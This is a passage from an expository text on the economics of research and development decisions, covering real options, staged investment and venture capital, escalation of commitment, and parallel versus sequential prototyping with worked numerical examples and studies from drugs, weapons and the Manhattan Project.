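Scherer's other objection, which matters more for planning research, is that developers learn different things at different speeds. In Scherer's data, they found out early whether a design was technically feasible, and their forecasts of cost and completion time improved gradually. They usually did not learn how reliable or useful the weapon would be until late. A cheap early test can therefore justify dropping a design that does not work, but it may be poor evidence that a working design will be reliable enough to use.

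### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Learning by waiting means getting information that arrives as time passes, whether or not anyone invests. A mining company learns the future price of copper this way. Learning by doing means getting information that comes only from building or using the technology. *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* (Crouzet and Eberly, 2026) gives the example of a drug company that cannot find out whether a drug will pass its trials until it runs them. Many projects involve both kinds of learning. The developers of Klein's fighters had to build and test aircraft to discover the technical problems, but they had to wait to learn which aircraft the air force would need five or ten years later.

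The difference determines how a company should respond when uncertainty grows. Suppose the project's possible returns widen from 180 or 40 to 200 or 20, while the average stays at 110.

| Situation | Returns of 180 or 40 | Returns of 200 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit the full 100 now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait one period, if the return will become known anyway | 36 | 45 |
| Start now, if spending the first 20 reveals the return | 30 | 40 |

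Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for delay if the investor can learn by waiting, but makes starting more valuable if the investor can learn only by starting. In both cases the investor gains from a higher top return and can avoid the lower bottom one, but in the second the investor must spend 20 to learn the return. A project can be worth starting even if always completing it would lose money on average. With equally likely returns of 160 or 20, committing the full 100 loses 10 on average, while spending 20 to learn the return and then deciding whether to spend the remaining 80 gains 20 on average.

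Crouzet and Eberly use a model by the economist Robert Pindyck to show the same contrast when information arrives gradually. A firm will receive a known payoff V when it finishes a project, but it does not know how much finishing will cost. It invests while the expected remaining cost is below a threshold C*, and pauses when the cost is above it. If the firm learns about the cost only by investing, and there is no discounting, the threshold is

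C* = (1 + σ²/2) × V,

where σ measures how uncertain the cost is. With σ at 40%, the firm should start a project that it expects to cost up to 1.08 times its payoff, because it can stop if the expected cost rises too far. More uncertainty raises the threshold, so the firm starts more projects. If the cost instead changes for outside reasons, such as wages or the price of materials, more uncertainty lowers the threshold, because the firm may do better to pause and see whether the cost falls. When both kinds of uncertainty are present, the effect depends on the mix, and at one particular mix the two influences cancel out.

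This could help explain why American firms cut spending on equipment and buildings sharply in recessions, when uncertainty tends to rise, but keep research spending steadier. In quarterly data, Crouzet and Eberly find that the ups and downs of the private economy have a correlation of 0.73 with investment in equipment and structures, and 0.45 with investment in research and development. Research spending rose relative to the size of the economy in the recessions of 1982, 1990, 2008 and 2020. These figures fit the model but do not test it directly, because they measure how investment moves with the economy rather than with uncertainty. Other economists have attributed the steadiness of research spending to the cost of adjusting research budgets, or to firms giving up less by doing research when business is slow.

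Ross, Fisch and Varga provide more direct evidence in *Unlocking the Value of Real Options*. They followed 551 divisions of German manufacturing firms and measured uncertainty by how unpredictable monthly sales were in each industry. When uncertainty was higher, the divisions spent less on the buildings and equipment needed to produce new products, but more on research. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in uncertainty went with about 5% more research spending relative to sales. They call this "act and see", in contrast to "wait and see".

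How research spending responded to uncertainty depended on how well a division could learn. In divisions with many technically trained employees, research spending relative to sales was 1.96 times as high at the greatest uncertainty as at the lowest, compared with 1.66 times in divisions with few. The increase was also larger in divisions that developed products close to their existing ones, unless the industry was mature. In the most mature industries, the divisions that concentrated most on related products spent about 12% less on research when uncertainty was greatest.

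The results support the predicted split between capital and research spending, but the reason for it is less clear. A firm learns about swings in its industry's sales mostly by waiting, since its own research does not reveal what customers will want next year. In Crouzet and Eberly's model, that kind of uncertainty favours delay. Ross and colleagues argue that research still helps a firm respond, by giving it more products to choose from and lowering the cost of making them. If so, the German firms were buying flexibility as well as information.

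## Investing in stages with the right to stop

Most development projects take several rounds of spending, and investors learn something from each round about whether the next is worthwhile. Staged investment treats such a project as a chain of options, in which each payment buys the right, but not the obligation, to make the next one. Economists call these real options, by analogy with financial options, which give the holder the right to buy a share later at a price agreed today. At a gate between stages, the investor reviews the evidence and decides whether to continue.

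### A chain of three payments

Suppose a company can develop a product in three stages. A laboratory test costs 5 and has a 40% chance of success. A field trial then costs 15 and has a 50% chance of success if the product passed the laboratory test. The last stage, building a factory, costs 80 and brings a return of 400. A product that fails the test or the trial earns nothing, and the work is quick enough that we can ignore discounting.

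The chance of passing both tests is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If the company had to commit the full 100 at the start, the project would be worth 0.2 × 400 − 100 = −20, so the company would reject it under the usual net present value rule.

Backward induction gives a different answer if the company can stop at each gate. Once both tests have gone well, building the factory is worth 400 − 80 = 320. Before the field trial, the project is worth 0.5 × 320 − 15 = 145. Before the laboratory test, it is worth 0.4 × 145 − 5 = 53.

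| Point in the project | Chance of final success | Value if the company must finish | Value if it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the laboratory test | 20% | −20 | 53 |
| After passing the laboratory test | 50% | 105 | 145 |
| After passing the field trial | 100% | 320 | 320 |

At the start, the right to stop is worth 73. The company has a 60% chance of stopping after the laboratory test and saving the remaining 95, which is worth 57, and a 20% chance of stopping after the field trial and saving the last 80, which is worth 16.

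The first stage is worth funding because paying for it does not commit the company to the rest. It costs 5 and gives the company a 40% chance of holding a project worth 145, a chance worth paying up to 58 for. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, give an example with longer odds. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $890 after its $110 cost, so the experiment is worth running if it costs less than $89.

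The value of a project that passes its gates tends to rise from stage to stage, as in the table. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) describes drug development as a chain of this kind, from discovery through three phases of clinical trials to an application and approval, and gives two reasons for the rise. The company has already paid for the earlier stages, so their cost no longer counts against the project, and the drug has passed tests it might have failed. In the example, most of the increase from 53 to 145 comes from passing the laboratory test, and very little from the 5 already spent.

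### How good the prospects must be

Each month's work on a real project usually raises or lowers the estimate of the finished product's value slightly, and rarely produces a clear pass or failure. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) derived a rule for deciding whether to keep funding such a project. In their model, the project pays nothing until every stage is complete, and its manager can stop at any moment.

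Let C be the expected cost of finishing from here, μ the current estimate of the final benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the possible benefits follow a bell curve and that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The manager should then continue if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ].

Here Y is drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and the right side is the average of the values of Y that are at least μ. When there is almost no uncertainty, the right side is close to μ if μ is positive, and the rule becomes the usual comparison of benefits with costs. Greater uncertainty raises the right side, so the manager can accept a lower estimate.

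The following figures apply the rule to a project that will cost 100 to finish.

| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest estimate that justifies continuing | Value of the project if the estimate is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 (the manager declines) |
| 50 | 79 | about 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 12 |
| 160 | −46 | 32 |
| 200 | −104 | 46 |

The threshold falls below zero once σ is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost. A company can then have good reason to work on a product that it expects to have negative value, because it will stop before completion unless the estimate improves. If the estimate is only just above such a threshold, the project will continue only if results are better than expected, so it can be right to start a project that will probably end early.

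The 5-15-80 project also has an expected benefit of 80, a cost of 100 and a standard deviation of 160. It is worth 53 instead of 32, partly because the company learns everything it needs after spending the first 20. Roberts and Weitzman assume slower learning, with half the standard deviation remaining when half the cost remains. They chose this as a compromise between Klein, who had suggested that uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost, and Scherer, who thought it often falls more slowly. If Klein was right, a company should continue readily in the early stages and become strict near the end, and if Scherer was right, it should do the reverse. The formula also leaves out sudden breakthroughs and setbacks, since it assumes that a small amount of work changes the estimate only slightly.

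Where a company can choose the order of the stages, Roberts and Weitzman advise starting with those that resolve the most uncertainty for their cost. If the company in the example ran the field trial before the laboratory test, the project would be worth 46.5 instead of 53, because the company would spend 15 before learning anything. The order of the costs can also decide whether a project is worthwhile. With the same chances of success but stages costing 80, 15 and 5, the project would be worth −7, even with the right to stop.

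### When the next stage is not free to keep

In Roberts and Weitzman's model, a company can always continue to the next stage by paying for it when the time comes. In practice, companies often have to reserve later stages in advance. Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Search with Planning*, mention clinical trials, which require early commitments to recruitment and manufacturing, and large AI systems, whose developers must secure data-centre capacity before they start. Their model adds a charge for access to later stages. Unlike in the 5-15-80 project, each stage can bring its own reward, and the company keeps the best one it has found when it stops.

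In the main example, an oil company can explore in up to three stages. Each stage costs 10 and is equally likely to yield oil worth 100 or nothing. Before starting, the company must also buy access to one, two or three stages, which costs 10, 25 or 45 respectively. It can add stages later.

Suppose the company has finished two stages and its best find so far is worth z. If it has already paid for access to the third, continuing is worth −10 + 50 + 0.5z, which is more than z when z is below 80. If it still has to pay 10 for access, continuing is worthwhile only when z is below 60. So if two companies facing the same geology each had a find worth 70, the one that had paid for access should continue and the one that hadn't should stop. Neither would be making the mistake of counting money already spent, because the earlier payment reduces what the company still has to spend to continue.

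The company's best plan is to pay for one stage at the start and add another only after a failure. This plan is worth 52.5, compared with 42.5 for paying for two stages at the start and 25 for paying for all three. If access were free, exploration would be worth 70, so the charge removes a quarter of its value even under the best plan.

The advantage of starting small depends on how much it costs to change the plan. In this example, buying access one stage at a time costs 30 in total, compared with 45 in advance. Sonal and colleagues acknowledge that expanding late usually costs more than committing early. If each later addition cost 30 instead of 10, starting with one stage would be no better than starting with two. Sonal and colleagues also find that a small chance of a very large reward favours paying for more stages at the start, because access to later stages is then worth more.

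Reservation charges can eliminate the benefit of staging. If the company in the 5-15-80 example had to pay part of the final 80 as a nonrefundable deposit before the laboratory test, each unit of deposit would reduce the project's value by 0.8. If the deposit were more than about 66, the project would not be worth starting.

### What venture capital shows

Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies that cannot easily borrow, are the best-known users of staged investment. They usually invest in rounds and tie each round to a milestone, such as proof that a technology works or that customers will buy the product. An investor who finds the evidence unconvincing can decline to invest in the next round.

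These firms seem to use rounds to keep control of their investments. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) reports that, in a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies, investors checked more often on those in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending. In such industries, outsiders find it hardest to judge progress and have the least to sell if a company fails. Distance seems to have a similar effect. *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Tian, 2011) reports that investors farther from a company tended to use more rounds, with less time between them and less money in each.

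Kerr and colleagues found that about 55% of American start-ups that received their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss for their investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the money invested accounted for about half of the total gross return. The researchers had to estimate many missing sale prices, but a wide range of assumptions gave similar results.

Investors also find it hard to pick winners in advance. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture capital firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. This figure understates the partners' judgement because the data exclude the companies they turned down, but it suggests that once a company has passed the first screening, an investor learns more from a small investment than from further study.

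In census data, 75% of companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 had closed by 2007, compared with 66% of companies without it, matched by industry, year and initial size. However, the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.64 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed 0.67 times as many as theirs had. One would expect this pattern from investors who drop failures and put more money into successes, but it does not show how much staging contributed, since venture capitalists also choose more promising companies and help to run them.

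The cost of an early test influences which industries attract venture capital. Kerr and colleagues report industry estimates that an internet company that would once have cost $5 million to set up could start for less than $50,000 a decade later. By contrast, finding out whether a new method of producing renewable energy is economical may require building a full-sized plant. Venture capitalists largely withdrew from such projects after a brief period of heavy investment.

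Drug development is also slow and expensive, but a biotechnology company can sell a project partway through, so its first investors do not have to pay for every later stage. If the first experiment raises a drug's chance of becoming a major success from 0.1% to 5%, a large pharmaceutical company may buy the project. Patents protect the discovery, and the buyer can check the experiment.

### An option only if someone will stop

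The value of 53 depends on the company stopping after a failed test. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* that dividing a large payment into smaller ones does not by itself create an option. The flexibility comes from being able to abandon the project, and many organisations find that hard.

A financial option has a visible market price and an expiry date, and its holder cannot change the value of the underlying share. Development projects often lack all three features. No failure proves that a project will never work. If a product fails in one market, its managers can try another, and if engineers miss a target, they can say they need more time or a different method.

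Like Magee's middle manager, the people running a project may have their careers at stake. Adner and Levinthal describe the executives above them as "holding the option" and the project's managers as "being the option". Managers at one technology company told them about a "death row" of projects that were repeatedly reprieved even though the company had formally recognised that they needed to end.

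The cost of failing to stop is easy to calculate in the example. Let q be the probability that the company will ignore both gates and finish the project whatever the tests show. The project is then worth

53(1 − q) − 20q = 53 − 73q.

The project's value is 16.5 if the company ignores its gates half the time (q = 0.5), and it reaches zero when q is about 0.73. Above that, the company should not begin. If the chance of ignoring a bad result applies separately at each gate, the break-even probability rises to about 0.82, because a company that continues after the first failure may still stop at the second gate.

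The second gate, which comes before the largest payment, protects the company most. If the company were willing to stop only at that gate, the project would be worth 44, provided that the field trial also exposed products that had failed in the laboratory. If it were willing to stop only at the first gate, the project would be worth 37.

### Do people continue after bad news?

The best-known experiment on this question is a management game. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1974) examined how people's later commitment depends on their responsibility for an earlier decision and on its results. In the version published in 1976, players who had chosen a research project themselves and then learned that it was doing badly gave it about 65% of the next round of funds. Staw attributed this to people trying to justify their earlier choices.

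Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed success. In the 1980s, Singer and Singer repeated the part in which players were responsible for a failing choice, and their 96 participants reinvested only 46% of the funds. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a failed replication from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a general habit of investing more after a failure. Companies may still continue bad projects for reasons that a short game cannot reproduce, such as the threat to a manager's job.

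Evidence from drug companies is closer to the decisions that staged investment requires. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compares large, established companies with smaller ones that had not yet developed a successful drug, using 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Managers of young companies with a single product appear reluctant to give up their only viable drug.

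Guedj and Scharfstein found that the smaller companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I, which mainly tests safety, to Phase II, which looks for early signs that the drug works. But these companies' drugs had much less promising Phase II results and were less likely to advance from there. The pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves.

Worse drugs alone would not explain why young companies advanced more of them at the first gate. The role of cash also suggests a failure to stop, since a company with money in the bank can continue without persuading outside investors. Established companies with several drugs in development were more willing to drop the weak ones, perhaps because their managers had other projects to move to. The researchers could not assign drugs to companies at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the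 result.

### Stopping rules and outside reviewers

Adner and Levinthal suggest setting milestones, strict deadlines and a fixed target market before a project starts, so that its managers cannot respond to every failure by proposing a new goal. In the example, the company could decide beforehand to pay for a field trial only if the laboratory test succeeds.

Such rules have a drawback, because a project that fails at its original aim may discover something else. Sonal and colleagues give the example of 3M, which tried to make a strong adhesive and produced a weak one. A company that held strictly to its original goal would have stopped there, but 3M sold the weak adhesive on notepaper in 1977, and the product later became popular as Post-it Notes. Adner and Levinthal therefore think the options approach suits well-defined investments, such as a foreign factory or a technology licence, better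 than open-ended research.

Other management scholars thought Adner and Levinthal had defined the scope of real options too narrowly. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real options as engines of choice and heterogeneity*, argued that option value exists wherever an investment creates future choices and a chance of privileged access to the results. According to Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, companies that neglect such investments suffer, so organisations develop rules of thumb to counter their biases. Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that stopping efficiently is not just a matter of better management, because a company that makes stopping easier also gives up some chances to discover new uses.

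The argument continues. *Deepening the real options debate*, a recent defence of the approach, acknowledges that management researchers were left thinking that real options had lost the debate, and that their use of the idea then began to stagnate. It argues that models of real options can include organisational constraints and biases. The calculation with q is a simple example. A company that doesn't always stop projects when it should can still use the options approach, but it has to base the valuation on its actual record of stopping. A valuation that assumes perfect discipline will be too high.

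Another remedy is to give the decision to someone who did not start the project. Venture capital firms often bring in new investors at each round so that outsiders judge the company. Kerr and colleagues compare this to university tenure decisions, which rely on external reviewers after a fixed period. Venture capitalists also negotiate the right to replace a chief executive. Some of the most successful firms have among the highest rates of abandoned projects in the industry, which Kerr and colleagues attribute partly to the firms' skill at designing tests and acting on the results.

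Evidence that changing the decision-maker works elsewhere is only limited. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the idea in a working organisation because most earlier studies had used students. They found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones, but no support for a second proposed remedy, reducing the risk that a project will fail.

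Organisations can also make stopping easier on the people involved. Kerr and colleagues describe research that recommends tolerating early failures while tying pay to long-term success, so that managers have less reason to hide bad news but still have a reason to work hard. An organisation that cannot stop projects tends to choose safer ones. This is sensible, since a company that always finishes what it starts should judge the 5-15-80 project by its value of −20 and decline it. But it misses projects that would be worthwhile for a competitor disciplined enough to stop.

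### The price of staging

Staging can also end good projects. A start-up that passes its milestone may reach the next round when investors have little money or have lost interest in its industry. Venture capitalists call this financing risk. If a successful product in the example had a 20% chance of failing to raise money at each gate, the project's value would fall from 53 to 31. Gates can also delay a project. If the delay at each gate reduced the value of everything after it by 10%, the project would be worth 41 instead of 53.

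Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, fitted a model to the funding histories of American start-ups that received their first early-stage round between 2005 and 2015. In the model, investors pay in small instalments because entrepreneurs may hide failure, but this means each start-up has to find more money before its latest instalment runs out. Parry estimates that about 40% of the start-ups closed even though they were worth continuing, and that half of these would have been sold or listed on a stock exchange if they had received further funding.

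The opposite mistake also occurs in the model, where at any time about 12% of the start-ups that still had money from their last round should already have closed. The two errors are connected because investors who worry about later funding make early instalments larger, which lets failing companies survive longer. In 2008, for example, the venture capital firm Sequoia advised its companies to "raise as much as possible".

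These percentages depend heavily on the model. Funding records show that a start-up closed, but not whether it would have succeeded with more money, so Parry has to infer this from the timing and size of the rounds. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, because a start-up that needs several rounds has several chances to run out of money for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

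These funding problems most affect projects that take a long time to develop, because they need more funding rounds and may have no buyer until late. Parry estimates that software and service companies make up 61% of American venture-backed start-ups, and that without these problems their share would fall to 53%, with science-based companies taking their place.

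## Building prototypes one after another or side by side

The product in the last section had only one design, so the company's choice at each gate was to continue or stop. Often a company has several possible designs and builds prototypes to find out which is best. In sequential prototyping, it builds them one after another and can use each result to decide what to do next. In parallel prototyping, it builds several at the same time. Building in sequence tends to save money, because the company can stop as soon as it finds a good design, while building in parallel tends to save time.

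### What a month of delay is worth

The economist Richard Nelson studied this choice for RAND, where Klein also worked. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that the case for parallel projects is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. An example from Nelson's 1961 article shows why. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells it and adds the sequential plans that Nelson left out.

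An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 0.4 chance that the tests will show a good design, which will take another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and turning it into a usable aircraft would take another $100 million and 50 months.

With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes at once, the air force needs only one of them to be good. The chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million, and the expected time is 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it makes the air force 24 percentage points less likely to have to finish a poor design, which saves $12 million on average.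 A third prototype would save only another $7.2 million, less than the $10 million it would cost.

When the air force builds prototypes one after another, it builds a second only if the first is poor, and a third only if the second is poor too. If all three are poor, it finishes a poor design anyway.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Total if each month costs $1 million |
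|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to two in sequence | 84 | 62.8 | 146.8 |
| Up to three in sequence | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two at once, then three more if both are poor | 84.7 | 49.5 | 134.2 |

If time does not matter, the best plan is to build up to three prototypes in sequence, which is the cheapest in the table. Among the first six plans, that one remains best as long as a month of delay costs the air force less than about $510,000. Building two at once is best between about $510,000 and $650,000, three at once up to about $2.2 million, and four at once above that. Nelson assumed a cost of $1 million a month, which makes three at once the best of the six.

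The plan in the last row mixes the two methods, using Nelson's figures. It is cheaper and faster than building two at once and stopping there, because the air force pays for the second round only 36% of the time. Scherer found the same pattern in a larger problem. If each trial has a 5% chance of success and the planner wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods, the cheapest schedule is 6 trials in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, because an early success makes the large later rounds unnecessary.

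Scherer also objected to treating delay as a fixed monthly charge. A finished product usually brings benefits for years, and a late one loses the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. The more valuable the product, the more a planner should spend on parallel work. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for a project in which each trial costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1% chance of success. A success brings $25,000 a year until year 25, and the discount rate is 6%.

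| Rounds allowed | Trials if every round fails | Chance of at least one success | Expected time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 |

Allowing a second round raises profit substantially, but a third and fourth add little. The gain comes entirely from being able to stop early, because Scherer assumed that failed trials give no information about the remaining ones.

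Parallel work is also more attractive when several successes are worth having. In the aircraft example, a second good design has no value, since the air force will build only one. A company that sells to customers with different tastes may profit from several products. A few products often earn most of the money, so a company that stops at its first success may miss a much larger one. In the studies that Scherer cites, the most profitable 10% of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of total profits, depending on the sample.

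### Designs that fail together

Nelson assumes in his figures that each design succeeds or fails independently. Scherer warns that this may not hold when a single organisation runs all the trials and favours the same broad technical approach in each. For example, two fighters that rely on the same new engine will both perform poorly if the engine does.

The effect of this can be calculated from Nelson's figures, although neither Nelson nor Scherer does so. Let ρ be the correlation between the two designs, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always turn out alike. The chance that both are poor is then 0.36 + 0.24ρ, and the expected cost of building two prototypes at once, in millions of dollars, is

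70 + 50 × (0.36 + 0.24ρ) = 88 + 12ρ.

Since one prototype costs $90 million on average, building two is cheaper only when ρ is below 1/6, which is quite a weak correlation. If the designs always turn out alike, the second prototype adds $10 million and saves no time.

Building two prototypes at once is still faster than building one for any correlation below 1, with an expected time of 50.8 + 7.2ρ months. If a month of delay costs $1 million, building two remains better until ρ reaches about 0.48. An air force in a hurry can therefore accept more similar designs than one that only wants to save money.

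Correlation is less of a problem when the air force builds the prototypes one after another, because it sees the first result before it pays for the second prototype. If the first design is poor, the chance that the second is good is 0.4 × (1 − ρ). A good design saves $50 million, so the second prototype is worth its $10 million cost if ρ is below 1/2, ignoring the cost of delay.

This gives planners a reason to prefer unlike designs, even if some look less promising, much as investors diversify a portfolio. Suppose the second prototype could be either a close relative of the first, with a 0.4 chance of being good and a correlation of 0.25, or an unrelated design with a 0.35 chance. Building the first design and its relative at once would cost $91 million on average, while building the first and the unrelated design would cost $89.5 million.

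### Which design to try first

A company that tries its designs one at a time also has to choose the order. Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives a simple rule for choosing it when the designs are independent and the company will use only the best one. The paper illustrates the rule with two technologies for making the same product more cheaply.

Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. Ignoring development time, alpha alone is worth 77.5 − 15 = 62.5, and omega alone is worth 48 − 20 = 28. The company should still try omega first, even though alpha costs less, has the higher average saving and cannot fail completely.

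If the company starts with alpha, it should then try omega whatever alpha saves. Even if alpha saves 100, omega offers a 20% chance of an extra 140, which is worth 28 and costs only 20. The company therefore always pays for both, and the plan is worth 75. If it starts with omega and finds the saving of 240, it can stop, because alpha cannot do better. It avoids paying 15 for alpha one time in five, or 3 on average, so starting with omega is worth 78.

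Weitzman's rule gives each option a reservation value z, which depends only on that option. It is the sure reward that would make someone who already had it indifferent between trying the option and stopping. Without discounting, z solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of the trial and x is its uncertain reward. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z is 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z is 140. The company should try the option with the highest reservation value first, continue in descending order, and stop when its best result so far is higher than every remaining reservation value.

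These undiscounted figures come from Beyhaghi and Cai's (2023) survey, *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*. In Weitzman's own version, alpha takes one period and omega two, with interest at 10% a period. The reservation values are then about 56 for alpha and 58 for omega. Starting with omega is still slightly better, worth 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega took three periods, its reservation value would fall to about 40, so alpha should come first.

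The riskier option can come first because the company does not have to use a bad result. If omega fails, the company still has alpha, so the severity of the failure does not affect omega's reservation value. But a higher top reward makes it more likely that one trial will end the search. This is the reverse of Bernanke's bad news principle, which concerns an investor who cannot escape a bad result after committing.

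If every design would bring the same reward when it works and nothing when it fails, Weitzman's rule is to start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar, so the rule does not always favour long shots. A design with a 20% chance that costs 5 to test should come before one with a 40% chance that costs 20. The design to test first is also not necessarily the most valuable. In Weitzman's example, a company that can afford only one trial should choose alpha, even though the rule does not put alpha first.

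The rule assumes that the company runs one trial at a time and finishes each trial it starts. Beyhaghi and Cai describe an extension to trials with several stages, in which the company can abandon an option partway through. Each option gets a new reservation value after each stage, and the company continues with the option that then has the highest value. This combines the choice between designs with the staged investment of the last section.

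Correlated designs are much harder to put in order. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a company should start with a design whose result is highly correlated with the others, since it would learn about all of them. Correlation can thus be useful when prototypes are built one after another, even though it reduces the value of building them in parallel. However, Beyhaghi and Cai report that no simple rule is available in general. If a company knows the correlations only from past data, the amount it needs to come even close to the best plan can grow exponentially with the number of options.

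### When one trial teaches about the next

Engineers can also learn from a failed prototype how to improve the next one. Suppose that in Nelson's example, what they learn from a poor first prototype raises the second design's chance of being good from 0.4 to 0.6. Building up to two in sequence would then cost $78 million and take 59.2 months on average, compared with $84 million and 62.8 months without the learning. Building two at once would be the better plan only if a month of delay cost more than about $1.2 million, compared with about $330,000 without the learning.

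Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, studied a simpler kind of learning. In one of their examples, an engineer has several possible shapes for the barrel of a door lock and knows that one of them is best, but not which. Each test shows whether one shape is the best. If it is not, the remaining shapes become more likely to be.

They found that the engineer should test the designs in batches, starting with the most likely ones. The right number of batches depends on the cost of a test compared with the cost of waiting for a round of results. The following figures apply their model to six equally likely designs, assuming that each test costs 1 and that the engineer tests even the last remaining design before using it.

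| Plan | Expected tests | Expected rounds | Total if a round's delay costs 0.1 | Total if it costs 2 | Total if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six at once | 6 | 1 | 6.1 | 8 | 16 |
| Four, then two | 4.67 | 1.33 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 18 |
| Two at a time | 4 | 2 | 4.2 | 8 | 24 |
| One at a time | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 10.5 | 38.5 |

It therefore makes sense to run tests one after another when they are expensive and side by side when they are slow. When new laboratory methods made it much cheaper to produce and test chemical compounds, drug companies went from testing perhaps 5 to 10 compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands. In the car industry, computer simulation has made tests both cheaper and faster. Lower costs encourage larger batches, but faster results reduce the delay from running tests in sequence, so the best batch could become larger or smaller.

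It is less clear how unreliable tests affect the choice. In a 1999 manuscript, Loch and colleagues concluded that unreliable tests favour parallel testing, because an engineer learns less from each test about what to try next. The abstract of the published version states the opposite conclusion.

Loch and colleagues found that a modular design, whose parts engineers can develop separately, can greatly reduce the cost of testing. For example, if a door has six possible handles and six possible locks that do not affect each other, engineers can cover them all with 12 tests. If each handle changes how each lock works, they have 36 combinations to consider.

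Teams that work at the same time can learn from each other too. Scherer notes that this strengthens the case for parallel work and might even make a long sequence slower and more expensive. The advantage of a sequence therefore depends on whether engineers learn more by studying a finished prototype or by comparing several unfinished ones.

### Parallel routes to the atomic bomb

The best-known case of parallel development is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its hardest problem was producing enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. According to Scherer, the authorities at first supported five methods, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. They carried four of them into production. They also developed two bomb designs and used one at Hiroshima and the other at Nagasaki.

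Expert opinion about the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the two most promising seemed to be gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, both ways of separating the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. Centrifuges proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled plans for a centrifuge plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion succeeded, and together with electromagnetic separation, which had not been one of the two favourites, it produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

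This history supports Nelson's argument that parallel work is valuable when experts cannot tell which approach is best and delay would be very damaging. An authority that had backed only centrifuges in 1941 would have lost at least a year. The Manhattan Project also shows that parallel routes can complement each other. It used two methods on the same material, whereas the air force in Nelson's example discards all but one design.

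However, the project is weak evidence about how often the strategy works. People remember it because it succeeded, and nobody can observe how a project with fewer routes would have done. It also had an unusually large budget and urgent deadline. Scherer's other examples have the same limitation. DuPont made 81 related compounds in its search for what became nylon, and Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. Companies that tried as many materials and found nothing are much less likely to appear in histories of invention. Scherer acknowledges that there is no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel paths.

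### Prototypes in weapons programmes

Larger samples are available for American weapons. *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development* (Drezner, 1992), also a RAND study, compared programmes that built prototypes with those that did not. It measured delays and cost growth against each programme's official estimates, after adjusting costs for inflation and for changes in the number of weapons ordered.

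| Average result | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Planned time to first delivery (months) | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| Actual time to first delivery (months) | 102.4 | 91.0 |
| Delay (months) | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Growth in development cost | 43% | 18% |
| Growth in total cost | 30% | 16% |

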